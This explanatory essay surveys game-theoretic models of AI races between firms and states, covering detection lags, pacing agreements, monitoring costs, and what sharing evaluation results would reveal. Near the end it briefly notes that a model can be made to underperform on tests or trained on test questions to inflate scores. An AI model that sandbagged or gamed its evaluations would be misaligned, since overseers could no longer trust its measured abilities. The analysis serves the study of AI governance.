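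Other measures give different gaps. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, shows the lag of open models falling from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap on Epoch's own index widened slightly after October 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag in cyber capabilities is 6 to 7 months.

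When followers can catch up quickly, a company loses less by coming second, which should lower its enmity. The race could still be decisive, because a lead of only a month could settle who won.

The two countries stayed in the same order, which is some evidence that luck does not easily overturn a national lead. If *m* were very low, a Chinese model would probably have reached the frontier first at least once in those years. But the United States may have had a large lead in capability, which is usually enough to win even when *m* is moderate.

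Individual models are harder to rank. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot may have chosen benchmarks that suited its model. Even so, when rivals each lead on some tasks, the winner may depend on which skills turn out to matter. A racer that doesn't know in advance which skills those are faces much the same uncertainty as luck would create.

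In their forum summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that leading laboratories publish capability results and still invest heavily in safety. They take this as a sign that the path of research is uncertain enough to discourage reckless racing. But laboratories might also invest in safety because customers want reliable products or because regulators are watching.

The strongest reason to expect a decisive race is that AI can speed up AI research. In Gan's model, the same computing power produces research ten times as fast at the end of the 18-month race as at the start. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months, and the second half takes only three.

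A constant lag in months therefore becomes a growing gap in capability. Under Gan's equations, a laboratory one month behind the leader trails by only about 1% of the total distance when the leader is one month into the race, but by about 25% when the leader finishes. If a customer or an army chooses between the two systems at that point, the one-month lead could decide the result.

Gan's own contest is much less decisive than this. A year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a one-month lead over a single rival gives it only about a 52% chance of winning the prize. Gan fitted this sensitivity to an assumed pace, but he also tests how much the results depend on it. If the contest is half as decisive, three racing laboratories take 29 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If it is twice as decisive, they take less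 than 15 months and the probability rises to 81%.

Roussel and colleagues also find that, in their model, greater technological uncertainty makes a pause a state's best choice in a wider range of conditions, because neither state can be sure that a sprint would win. They don't test whether revealing who is ahead would help, so their result supports the view that chance in research generally encourages restraint, but it doesn't address the disputed comparison between private and public information.

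Decisiveness can also change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how confident developers are about the remaining technical steps and how fast they expect to progress. In 2023 they cited a survey in which experts thought human-level AI was still decades away. Gan's figure of 18 months comes from a 2026 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. This scenario is not a measurement, but if a developer believed it, they would have good reason to treat the race as more decisive than it seemed in 2023.

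If *m* rises as AI takes over more of the research, racers can exchange scores more safely early in the race than near the end. Old scores would also be much less useful once progress sped up. Two laboratories that were level a year earlier might by then be far apart, or only a few weeks apart when a lead of a few weeks was enough to decide the race.

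## Why it matters to see a rival slow down

AI development goes on for years, so a company that sees its rival slow down can slow down too. To do that, it has to know what its rival is doing, as well as how far ahead or behind its rival is.

Fudenberg and Koh study this kind of race in two models. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can only stop for good, while in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm can change speed at any time. In both, restraint is generally easier when each firm can quickly see what the other is doing, but seeing it sooner can do harm when the firms distrust each other.

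### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes if it hasn't already, depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Once both firms have stopped, disaster can no longer strike, and each keeps earning from what it has built.

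A firm that continues a little longer gains some profit but risks losing all of it. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year. The risk of losing everything starts at a rate of 10% a year and doubles every year, so it reaches 50% after about 2.3 years. From then on, a firm whose rival has stopped is better off stopping too.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past this point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop as well, so it can end the danger for both. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this kind of limit holds in every equilibrium, under fairly mild assumptions about profits and risk. The firms don't need a contract, but each must know that the other is rational.

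Seeing each other stop puts a ceiling on the race, but competition can push that ceiling well past the point where a firm would stop if its rival never started. In one of the paper's examples, two firms compete for shares of a market. If the shares are fixed, the ceiling is 1.0 unit of development. If the shares depend moderately on who is ahead, the ceiling is 3.5 units, while a firm whose rival never started would stop after about 1.9.

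### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose that when one firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay, the detection lag. A firm that stops alone loses some of its profits as its rival moves ahead. The danger also continues, because the rival is still developing.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with four constant rates, which are easiest to read if one unit of time is a year. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r* of 0.1. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α* of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate *β* of 0.25. The hazard *λ* is 1, so a disaster takes a year to arrive on average. At these rates it would be best for both firms to stop immediately. Measured in years of current profits, the outcomes are worth:

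| Outcome | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| both stop at once | 10 |
| both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| the firm stops and its rival never notices | 0.74 |

Each firm would much rather stop together than race, but it would rather race than stop unnoticed. Stopping alone is better than racing only if the average detection lag is shorter than

(*λ* − *α* + *β*)/(*rα*),

which is 15 years here. That is surprisingly long, since the rival would have only a one-in-16 chance of noticing before a disaster. But a joint stop is worth so much more than a race that even this small chance is enough. With a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.3, the longest tolerable lag falls to 2.3 years.

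If the lag is longer than this limit, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though there are also equilibria in which both firms stop. A lag this long therefore makes a fatal race possible, but not inevitable, between two firms that would both prefer to stop.

If news travels fast enough, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, but they may stop late. Each would like to stop second, because the firm that keeps going until it has proof that its rival has stopped finishes with the better technology. This is a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. When news arrives with only a short lag, neither holds out for long, because stopping second brings little advantage and every extra month of racing endangers both firms.

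Fudenberg and Koh show that once detection is fast, the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag. In the example with a hazard of 1, their formula gives an overshoot of at most about five months of development if detection takes a week on average, and about 15 days if it takes a day. The chance of disaster during the overshoot is then at most 34% with a week's lag and 4% with a day's. The actual overshoot could be much shorter, but when the technology is this dangerous, finding out within a day rather than a week could matter a great deal.

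### A rival that might never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop under the right conditions. Now suppose it thinks the rival might be one that wouldn't stop under any conditions. Fudenberg and Koh call a firm that would never stop "crazy", though a company that didn't believe in the danger would behave the same way. Trust is the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

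With the same rates and an average detection lag of two years, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium if trust is below 8.7%. If trust is between 8.7% and 17.4%, willing firms stop immediately in one equilibrium and race forever in another. If trust is above 17.4%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Two willing firms might still fail to stop, but this becomes unlikely as trust grows. At 50% trust, the chance is at most 4.4%.

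The boundaries between the zones depend on how quickly news arrives:

| Average detection lag | Every equilibrium is a race to disaster if trust is below | Racing forever is not an equilibrium if trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 15 months | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |

Detecting a rival's slowdown sooner can make a race more dangerous before it makes it safer. Two firms with a trust of 8.3% can both stop immediately if the detection lag is four years. If the lag is two years or 15 months, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. At six months, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

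This happens because firms can coordinate in two ways, and faster news affects each differently. They can both stop at an agreed moment. A firm that does so gets 10 if its rival also stops and 0.74 if the rival never does, which averages 1.51 if it sees an 8.3% chance that the rival will stop (its trust). It could instead keep developing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. With a four-year lag, waiting for proof is worth 1.42 on average, so the firm stops as agreed. With a two-year lag, waiting is worth 1.53 because the firm expects to spend less time in danger before the proof arrives, so both firms wait and neither stops.

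The other way is for one firm to stop first and hope that its rival follows. This works better when news travels faster, because a willing rival follows sooner. If the news takes six months to arrive, stopping first is worth 1.20 on average, slightly more than the 1.18 from racing forever. If it takes two years, stopping first is worth only 0.95.

The percentages are low because racing is so dangerous in this example that even a small chance of a joint stop is valuable. They are not estimates of how much trust real companies would need. The more informative result is the pattern that two wary rivals who improve their monitoring only a little may each decide to wait for the other. If trust is below about 4.7% in this example, even instant detection is not enough.

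### Slowing down instead of stopping

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can't restart and that danger ends when development does. The July version considers dropping both assumptions. If firms could restart, a race might go past the ceiling, but the threat of resuming could also persuade firms to stop well before it. If the danger continued after development stopped, firms would respond to how fast it was growing instead of how high it was.

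Suppose another year of development raises a firm's profits by 50% and permanently adds 15 percentage points to the annual hazard, and the discount rate is 10%. A firm already facing a hazard of 10% would stop, because the added danger costs it 0.15/(0.1 + 0.1), or 75% of the value of its future profits. A firm facing a hazard of 40%, the kind Fudenberg and Koh describe as having "nothing left to lose", would continue, because the added danger costs it only 30%.

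*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models a race in which firms can restart after pausing and danger can persist during a pause. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), while a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either firm is above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and this risk remains until the threshold catches up, even if both firms pause. Pacing means staying level with the threshold, a policy that several heads of AI companies publicly supported in September 2026.

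The symbols *α*, *β* and *r* have the same meanings as before. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, the equilibria depend on two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing from every position is not.

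Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed. If both firms race, each gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, so each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) than if both pace. When the hazard is lower than this, both firms do better racing together than pacing together, so they have no reason to slow down.

The higher cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. The rival's progress hurts the leader whether or not it slows down, so slowing to the safety threshold costs the leader the full (1 − *g*)*α* in profit growth. If the hazard is higher than this, a short slowdown is worth it even against such a rival. (If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh compare the cutoffs with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

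For example, let *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, with a constant hazard above the threshold. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. Pacing forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 0.40 times a firm's current rate of profit. Racing forever is worth 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) times that rate, which is 0.345 at a hazard of 0.9. Both firms would rather pace, but each could still race because it expects the other to.

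Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, because a firm gives up less speed by moving only as fast as safety progress. Greater patience can also help, since a patient firm cares more about the higher hazards it would face later in a race.

### What a leader gives up by waiting

In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may wait for it, and then the two pace together. Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1, and the hazard is 0.9. If the leader advances only as fast as safety does, the laggard catches up after 0.2 units of time.

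Waiting is worth 0.370 to the leader if both firms then pace, compared with 0.345 for racing immediately. If the rival keeps racing after catching up, waiting is worth only 0.340, because the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do once they are level.

Whether the leader waits also depends on the size of its lead. By the same calculation, a leader at the threshold waits only if its lead is at most about 0.29 when the hazard is 0.9, or about 0.10 when it is 0.7. A leader with a larger lead keeps racing because it would spend too long losing its advantage while it waited. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a large known lead makes the leader more careful. The race in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no finish line after which the leader can relax. The leader keeps profiting from its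 lead for as long as it stays ahead and no disaster happens.

A government that feared its rival more than it feared an accident would probably be even less willing to wait.

### How long progress can stay hidden

So far, each firm in this model could always see the other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only on release, after a fixed lag *L*. Both firms start out pacing. Each keeps pacing as long as everything it sees is consistent with the other doing the same, and races forever once it sees the other depart from this.

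A firm that starts racing in secret therefore has *L* units of time before its rival responds, and keeps the lead it has gained. With the same *α*, *β*, *r* and *g*, the value of cheating in this way is

*B*(*L*) = (1 − *x*)/(1.5 + *λ*) + *x*/(2 + *λ*), where *x* = exp(−(1.5 + *λ*)*L*).

The first part is what the cheat earns before its rival notices, and the second is what it earns afterwards. Both are measured from when the faster progress starts to bring in profits, because a model earns nothing before release. Pacing is worth *P*(0) = 0.40, so the longest lag at which firms keep pacing is the *L* where *B*(*L*) = 0.40.

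At a hazard of 0.9, this means that

(1 − *x*)/2.4 + *x*/2.9 = 0.40,

which gives *x* = 0.232. Since *x* = exp(−2.4*L*), the longest lag is −ln(0.232)/2.4, or about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.7, the denominators are 2.2 and 2.7, *x* is 0.648, and the longest lag is about 0.20.

| Hazard | Value of cheating if the rival responds at once | Value of cheating if the rival never notices | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
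|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | any |

Pacing is worth 0.40 in every row. At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm gains nothing by cheating even if its rival never finds out, because it is too likely to cause a disaster that ruins it too. At lower hazards, fear of disaster is not enough to prevent cheating, and the firms also need to fear each other's response. Transparency therefore matters most when the technology is dangerous enough to make pacing worthwhile but not so dangerous that a firm would hold back without being watched.

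How long these lags are in years depends on the length of a unit of time. If a unit is ten years, firms discount future profits at 30% a year, a hazard of 0.9 is 9% a year, and the longest lag that still allows pacing is about six years. With a hazard of 7% a year, the longest lag is about two years. If development, profits, safety and danger all moved ten times as fast, these limits would shrink to about seven months and about ten weeks, respectively. A company that kept its old release schedule could then make pacing impossible without becoming any more secretive.

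Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, perhaps by having an outside evaluator, such as the AI testing organisation METR, work inside the company. In this model, a firm deciding whether to keep to the agreed pace needs to know only whether its rival has exceeded it. An evaluator might be able to report that without publishing the rival's exact capability.

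In this version, hidden models create neither profit nor danger until they are released. In reality, a company can use an internal model to speed up its research, which makes secret racing more tempting, but the model could also cause a disaster before release, which makes secret racing less tempting. The true limit could therefore be shorter or longer than the one in the table.

Racing also remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, even when the hazard is above 1. If two firms are level and one will race whatever happens, the other would lose profits by slowing down without reducing the danger, because the racer alone determines how far the technology advances. Transparency can make pacing possible, but each firm still has to expect the other to pace.

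### Why visible conduct helps when visible standing may not

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that learns it is close to its rival can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up, and its rival can't see that decision and respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can expect its rival to notice whether it holds back or speeds up and to do the same, so transparency makes restraint more rewarding.

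The warnings about close races may still be right despite these results, because firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models can choose only how fast or how far to develop. Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, they can't skip precautions while keeping the same speed. If racers exchanged scores repeatedly, they would see how close they were as well as how fast each was moving, which could encourage both restraint and corner-cutting. Which effect was stronger would probably depend on whether each racer could also see how carefully the other was working.

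Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models also assume that the firms know the hazard and agree about it. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes 0.4. The second firm would race even if it could see its rival pacing, because it thinks racing is better for both of them. Evidence about the danger would do more to change its behaviour than evidence about its rival.

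The models have only two firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms if every firm sees each stop immediately, but they prove the results on delayed news only for two. A third developer who refused to slow down would be like the rival who never stops. The others could not end the danger even if they could observe one another perfectly.

### A pause between two states

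States are a harder case, because a temporary lead might give one power over the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two states in which each can respond to a breach by resuming development. A government could do this without attacking anyone.

In his main example, the laggard is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader alone stopped, the laggard would need 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it would have less to copy as it got closer. If both states pause, the capability gap stays the same, but the laggard's computing power keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme that started a year into the pause would therefore catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would need 5.7 months.

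Test scores would show the same gap throughout the pause, even though the leader would have less and less time to react to cheating. A monitoring system that took ten months to discover a breach would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. The states would therefore have to track each other's computing power as well as test scores.

Monitoring doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. Gan gives cooperation a value of 2.5, successful cheating 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If the other state discovers the cheating in time, the result is an open race. Cheating therefore stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. But at that level of monitoring, an attempt to cheat would still succeed 68% of the time, so a government unsure whether its rival had made the same calculation would not be very reassured.

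Monitoring also costs money, and shorter response times require more of it. At the costs Gan assumes, both states are willing to pay for enough monitoring only during the first 18.9 months of a pause. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months. If the states also agree to match each other's safety research and can verify this, cooperation becomes more valuable and remains possible until month 25.5 at the original cost. An open race also remains an equilibrium, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

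Nearly equal states find it harder to keep the agreement. At the start of the pause, a laggard that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for a deal at the original monitoring cost. If the two states were exactly level, any secret progress would immediately put the cheating state ahead, so a pause could work only if a decisive advantage required a substantial lead. But in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms that are level can slow down together, because a small lead brings only a little extra profit. Seeing what a rival does therefore does most to sustain restraint when there is time to respond before a lead becomes decisive.

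The government must also be willing to carry out its response. In Gan's scenario, a race between the two states has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe if it begins at the start of the pause. When he puts the scenario's risks into the agreement model, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, even after discovering that the laggard had cheated. The laggard knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the leader's threat to race credible. Cooperation is then possible until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive.

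## What shared test results would tell a leader and a laggard

If two rival states exchange test scores and believe them, both learn how large the gap between them is. The leader then decides how to use its lead, and the laggard decides whether it can still win and what it would risk to win.

### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that are gradually learning to use a dangerous technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and always knows the other's level. In every period, a state can deploy the technology or wait in the hope of understanding it better. At level 3, it can deploy without danger. Below that, it can choose a weaker version than its knowledge allows, which is less likely to win but less likely to cause a disaster.

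Suppose the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and each has a 1% chance of moving up a level in any period. When the laggard deploys, it has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise nothing happens. At level 2 it could deploy an equally powerful version much more safely, with a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster. The leader is already doing this. (The settings come from one of the paper's charts, apart from the power of the weaker version, which the chart varies.)

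Each state's loss is 1 if there is a disaster and *e*, its enmity, if its rival wins. If the laggard's deployment ends the race, it causes a disaster 11 times out of 14, so the laggard's expected loss from gambling is 0.79. When enmity is 0.9, its expected loss from waiting is about 0.88, because the leader will probably win, so the laggard gambles. When enmity is 0.6, the expected loss from waiting falls to about 0.61, so the laggard waits.

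With the hostile laggard, the race has a 41% chance of ending in disaster. If the laggard reaches level 2, the chance falls to 7%, because the laggard can then compete without taking an 11% risk each time. With the less hostile laggard, the chance is about 7% whether or not the laggard has caught up.

Stafford and colleagues prove that, over a range of settings, a gap is more dangerous than a tie only if enmity is high and the laggard's technology works fairly well. If enmity is low or the technology works poorly, the laggard holds back until it catches up. Catching up then raises the risk because a second state starts to deploy, though the rise is tiny in the example.

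This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that a tie between hostile racers was the most dangerous case. The models differ in what a racer gains by being reckless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each of two tied racers can turn defeat into certain victory with a tiny cut in safety. In Stafford and colleagues' model, no deployment below level 3 guarantees a win, and a state that knows more can get the same performance at less risk. If AI developers mostly learn how to make a given system safer as they advance, helping a hostile laggard catch up could reduce the danger.

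Stafford and colleagues don't compare openness with secrecy directly, because both states in their model always know each other's level. But in the example with an enmity of 0.9, two states at level 1 would both do better to wait. A laggard that wrongly believed it was even with the leader would therefore wait until it learned from a test, or from the leader's own deployment, that it was behind. Learning this could then prompt it to gamble.

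### When a laggard gives up

Economists who study patent races have found that bad news can also make a laggard quit. In 1983, Fudenberg and three other economists showed that a firm may drop out when it is only slightly behind, if it cannot leapfrog the leader. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in 1987 that the leader tends to work harder than the follower, and that both work harder as the gap narrows. Disclosing a large gap should therefore slow such a race.

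But news of a rival's progress also shows that progress is possible. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) studies what the organiser of an innovation contest should disclose, and when. If contestants doubt that the goal is attainable, hearing that a competitor has got halfway encourages them. Once they are confident that it is attainable, the same news mainly shows them that they are losing. An organiser who wants everyone to keep working has to balance these effects. A government may instead want its rival to slow down, but a spectacular test result may convince the rival either that it can't win or that it should spend far more.

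States are also less likely to quit than firms. Suppose a laggard has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 1, and staying in the race costs 0.15. A firm that would lose only the prize should quit, because its chance is worth 0.10. A state might also lose security worth 1 if it is defeated, which makes the difference between winning and losing 2. Its 10% chance is then worth 0.20, so it stays in.

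Being far behind may not discourage a laggard if the research is useful even to the loser. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race in which each ordinary advance brings some benefit, even if another state wins the final prize. If the benefit is large enough, a laggard keeps researching even when its chance of winning is almost zero. AI probably fits this model better than a patent race does, because a country can use a second-best model in its factories, hospitals and armed forces.

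### A pact that depends on the size of the gap

Stafford and Trager ask whether a leader could persuade a laggard to leave the race by sharing knowledge with it. Their title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

In the model, research produces discoveries at random. One of them will eventually be transformative AI, which gives the state that finds it a lasting advantage. Research also causes accidents that harm both states. Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap the same. If either state breaks the pact, they race from then on.

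The leader shares its older discoveries with the laggard but is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a steady supply of knowledge without doing the experiments itself, in exchange for giving up its chance of winning. Both benefit from fewer accidents, since only one state is experimenting.

In one of Stafford and Trager's cases, the winner gains 1 in every later period and the loser loses 4. The pact then holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to stay out of the race. If the leader is three or more ahead, it is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. If the loser lost only 1, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader never would, because it would have less to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of cooperation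 easier.

The range of capability gaps at which a leader and a laggard can make a deal depends on how much ordinary advances are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out of the race without a deal, and if they are worth a great deal, no deal is possible at any gap.

Accurate test results could help two states find such a bargain. When only a gap of two discoveries works, a leader that overestimated its lead by one would refuse a deal it should accept. But test scores don't count discoveries, and the states would need a way to decide how much knowledge to hand over. Stafford and Trager suggest the leader could give the laggard all its research up to a certain date.

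Neither state needs to see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that can do research in secret. The pact can still hold if transformative AI is likely to be a long way off, or if accidents are frequent or severe, because secret research is then not worth the risk. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises to share one on a fixed schedule. But an unlucky leader may have nothing new to share, and the pact collapses because the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating. An outside evaluator who could confirm that the leader had made no progress might save it.

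Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the agreement. If the leader instead paid the laggard to stay out, the gap would grow while the laggard did nothing, and eventually the leader would have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 could build a bomb within a decade. The final text promised these countries help with civilian nuclear technology. By Stafford and Trager's count, about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so.

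The example is imperfect because the leaders already had the bomb, and alliances also gave many countries a reason to go without one. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that countries that had joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. In AI, it is probably even harder to separate knowledge a leader could safely share from knowledge that would help a laggard overtake it.

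The table sets out how each side might respond to the gap it sees.

| Gap | Who sees it | Likely response | What could change it | Where the prediction comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large | leader | relax and take more precautions | profits that depend on staying ahead, which can keep it racing | Armstrong and colleagues; Fudenberg and Koh for the exception |
| large | laggard | quit | useful ordinary advances, which can keep it researching | patent-race models; Stafford and Trager for the exception |
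| large | laggard | steal the leader's models or methods | good security at the leader's laboratories | *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* |
| moderate | leader | bargain by sharing knowledge | a lead so large that it needs no deal | Stafford and Trager |
| moderate | laggard | gamble on unsafe technology | low enmity, or technology that barely works | Stafford and colleagues |
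| small | leader or laggard | sprint and cut safety | chance in research, or a rival that can see and match restraint | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues; Fudenberg and Koh |

The two sides' responses can also interfere with each other. If a leader relaxes because a test shows that it is far ahead, and the laggard steals its model a month later, the race becomes close without the leader knowing. The leader is then worse off than if it had no score, because it is relying on an outdated one.

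### What different tests give away

In these models, each side's progress is a single number that both sides can see. Real evaluations measure several things, and a rival can use the results in different ways.

Tests of general capabilities, such as programming and mathematics, come closest to measuring who is ahead. Developers already publish many of these scores for their deployed models, so governments would learn little from exchanging them.

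Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, bear more directly on what governments fear, but they are harder to share. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that a developer who wants to build a dangerous capability can use a test for it to measure progress. Testing a model's hacking ability may also reveal sensitive information about the systems it would attack.

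Safeguard tests measure how well a developer prevents its model from doing harm, for example by making it refuse dangerous requests. The results show how careful a rival is but reveal little about how capable its model is. However, anyone who reads a detailed report of which tricks get past the safeguards could use those tricks themselves.

A state that shared its test methods might help its rival improve its models, because evaluators develop ways to draw out a model's best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to think step by step. This greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers now include it in a model's standing instructions.

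*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, should share with other countries' institutes. It recommends sharing standards, testing software and definitions of AI incidents by default, and deciding case by case whether to share results on released models and detailed test methods. It recommends generally withholding results on unreleased models until release, and withholding access to the models themselves.

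Thurnherr is writing about a network of mostly friendly governments, so rivals would presumably be even more cautious about sharing results on unreleased models. Yet a rival would need those results to know the real gap. Her reason for withholding them also concerns the companies, which may stop giving an institute information if it passes on their secrets and they aren't legally obliged to cooperate. A government that shared results to reassure its rival could then end up knowing less about its own laboratories.

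Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals could more easily cooperate on shared safety procedures and on verification, which means confirming a claim someone has already made. An evaluation might try to discover what data a developer used to train a model, whereas verification would only check the developer's claim that it used a particular dataset. They compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. A state could likewise announce a test score and let its rival check it. The rival would learn nothing beyond the announcement, but the state would still choose what to announce.

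### Why a score may misstate the gap

Scores for deployed models can make a race look closer or less close than it is. Suppose the laggard's best model is eight months behind the leader's. If the leader keeps each model in-house for six months and the laggard releases its models at once, the deployed models are two months apart. If the laggard holds its models for six months and the leader releases at once, they are 14 months apart. Two governments comparing public scores could therefore choose the wrong row of the table above even if no one lied.

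When a company keeps some models private, outsiders can also miss a change in its pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses Anthropic's results on a combined index of AI capabilities. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) From the public models alone, someone could argue that the company made one sudden jump and then continued at its old rate. Once Mowshowitz includes the internal models, that argument no longer fits the results, and progress is clearly speeding up.

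A state could deceive its rival by submitting a weak model or making a strong one underperform. A leader might do this to avoid alarming its rival. Faking a high score is harder, but a developer can inflate a model's score by training it on the test questions or very similar ones. A high score on questions the developer could not have seen is therefore good evidence of ability, while a low score is much weaker evidence of inability.

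A state's goal determines whether it would want to overstate or understate its capabilities. In the case where Stafford and Trager's pact works only when the leader is two discoveries ahead, a laggard three behind would want to seem closer, because the leader would otherwise refuse to share. A leader only one ahead would want to seem further ahead, because the laggard would otherwise race. Both would be exaggerating their strength, so each would have reason to distrust the other's scores when a deal was within reach.

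An honest score may still be ambiguous. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain behaviour by the model. Comparing developers is even harder. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on the capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's estimate for models from all developers is 1.4 times. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do, in which case equal scores would not mean equal ability.

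Refusing a test can suggest weakness, as in the bargaining examples, but a very strong state may also refuse because it fears that news of its lead would provoke sabotage. Suppose a rival's capability could be anything from 1 to 10. If states at 1, 2, 9 and 10 would all refuse, the other side learns from a refusal that its rival is at one of the extremes, which may be more frightening than knowing nothing. Requiring every state to take the test would avoid this problem.

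Some laggards say publicly that they are behind. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its V4 model as three to six months behind the best models. Companies usually exaggerate their products, so an admission like this is easier to believe than a boast, but it is weak evidence about anything the company has not released.

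### Assessors inside the companies

One way to measure internal models is to put independent testers inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic compares the assessors to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can remove information in certain narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

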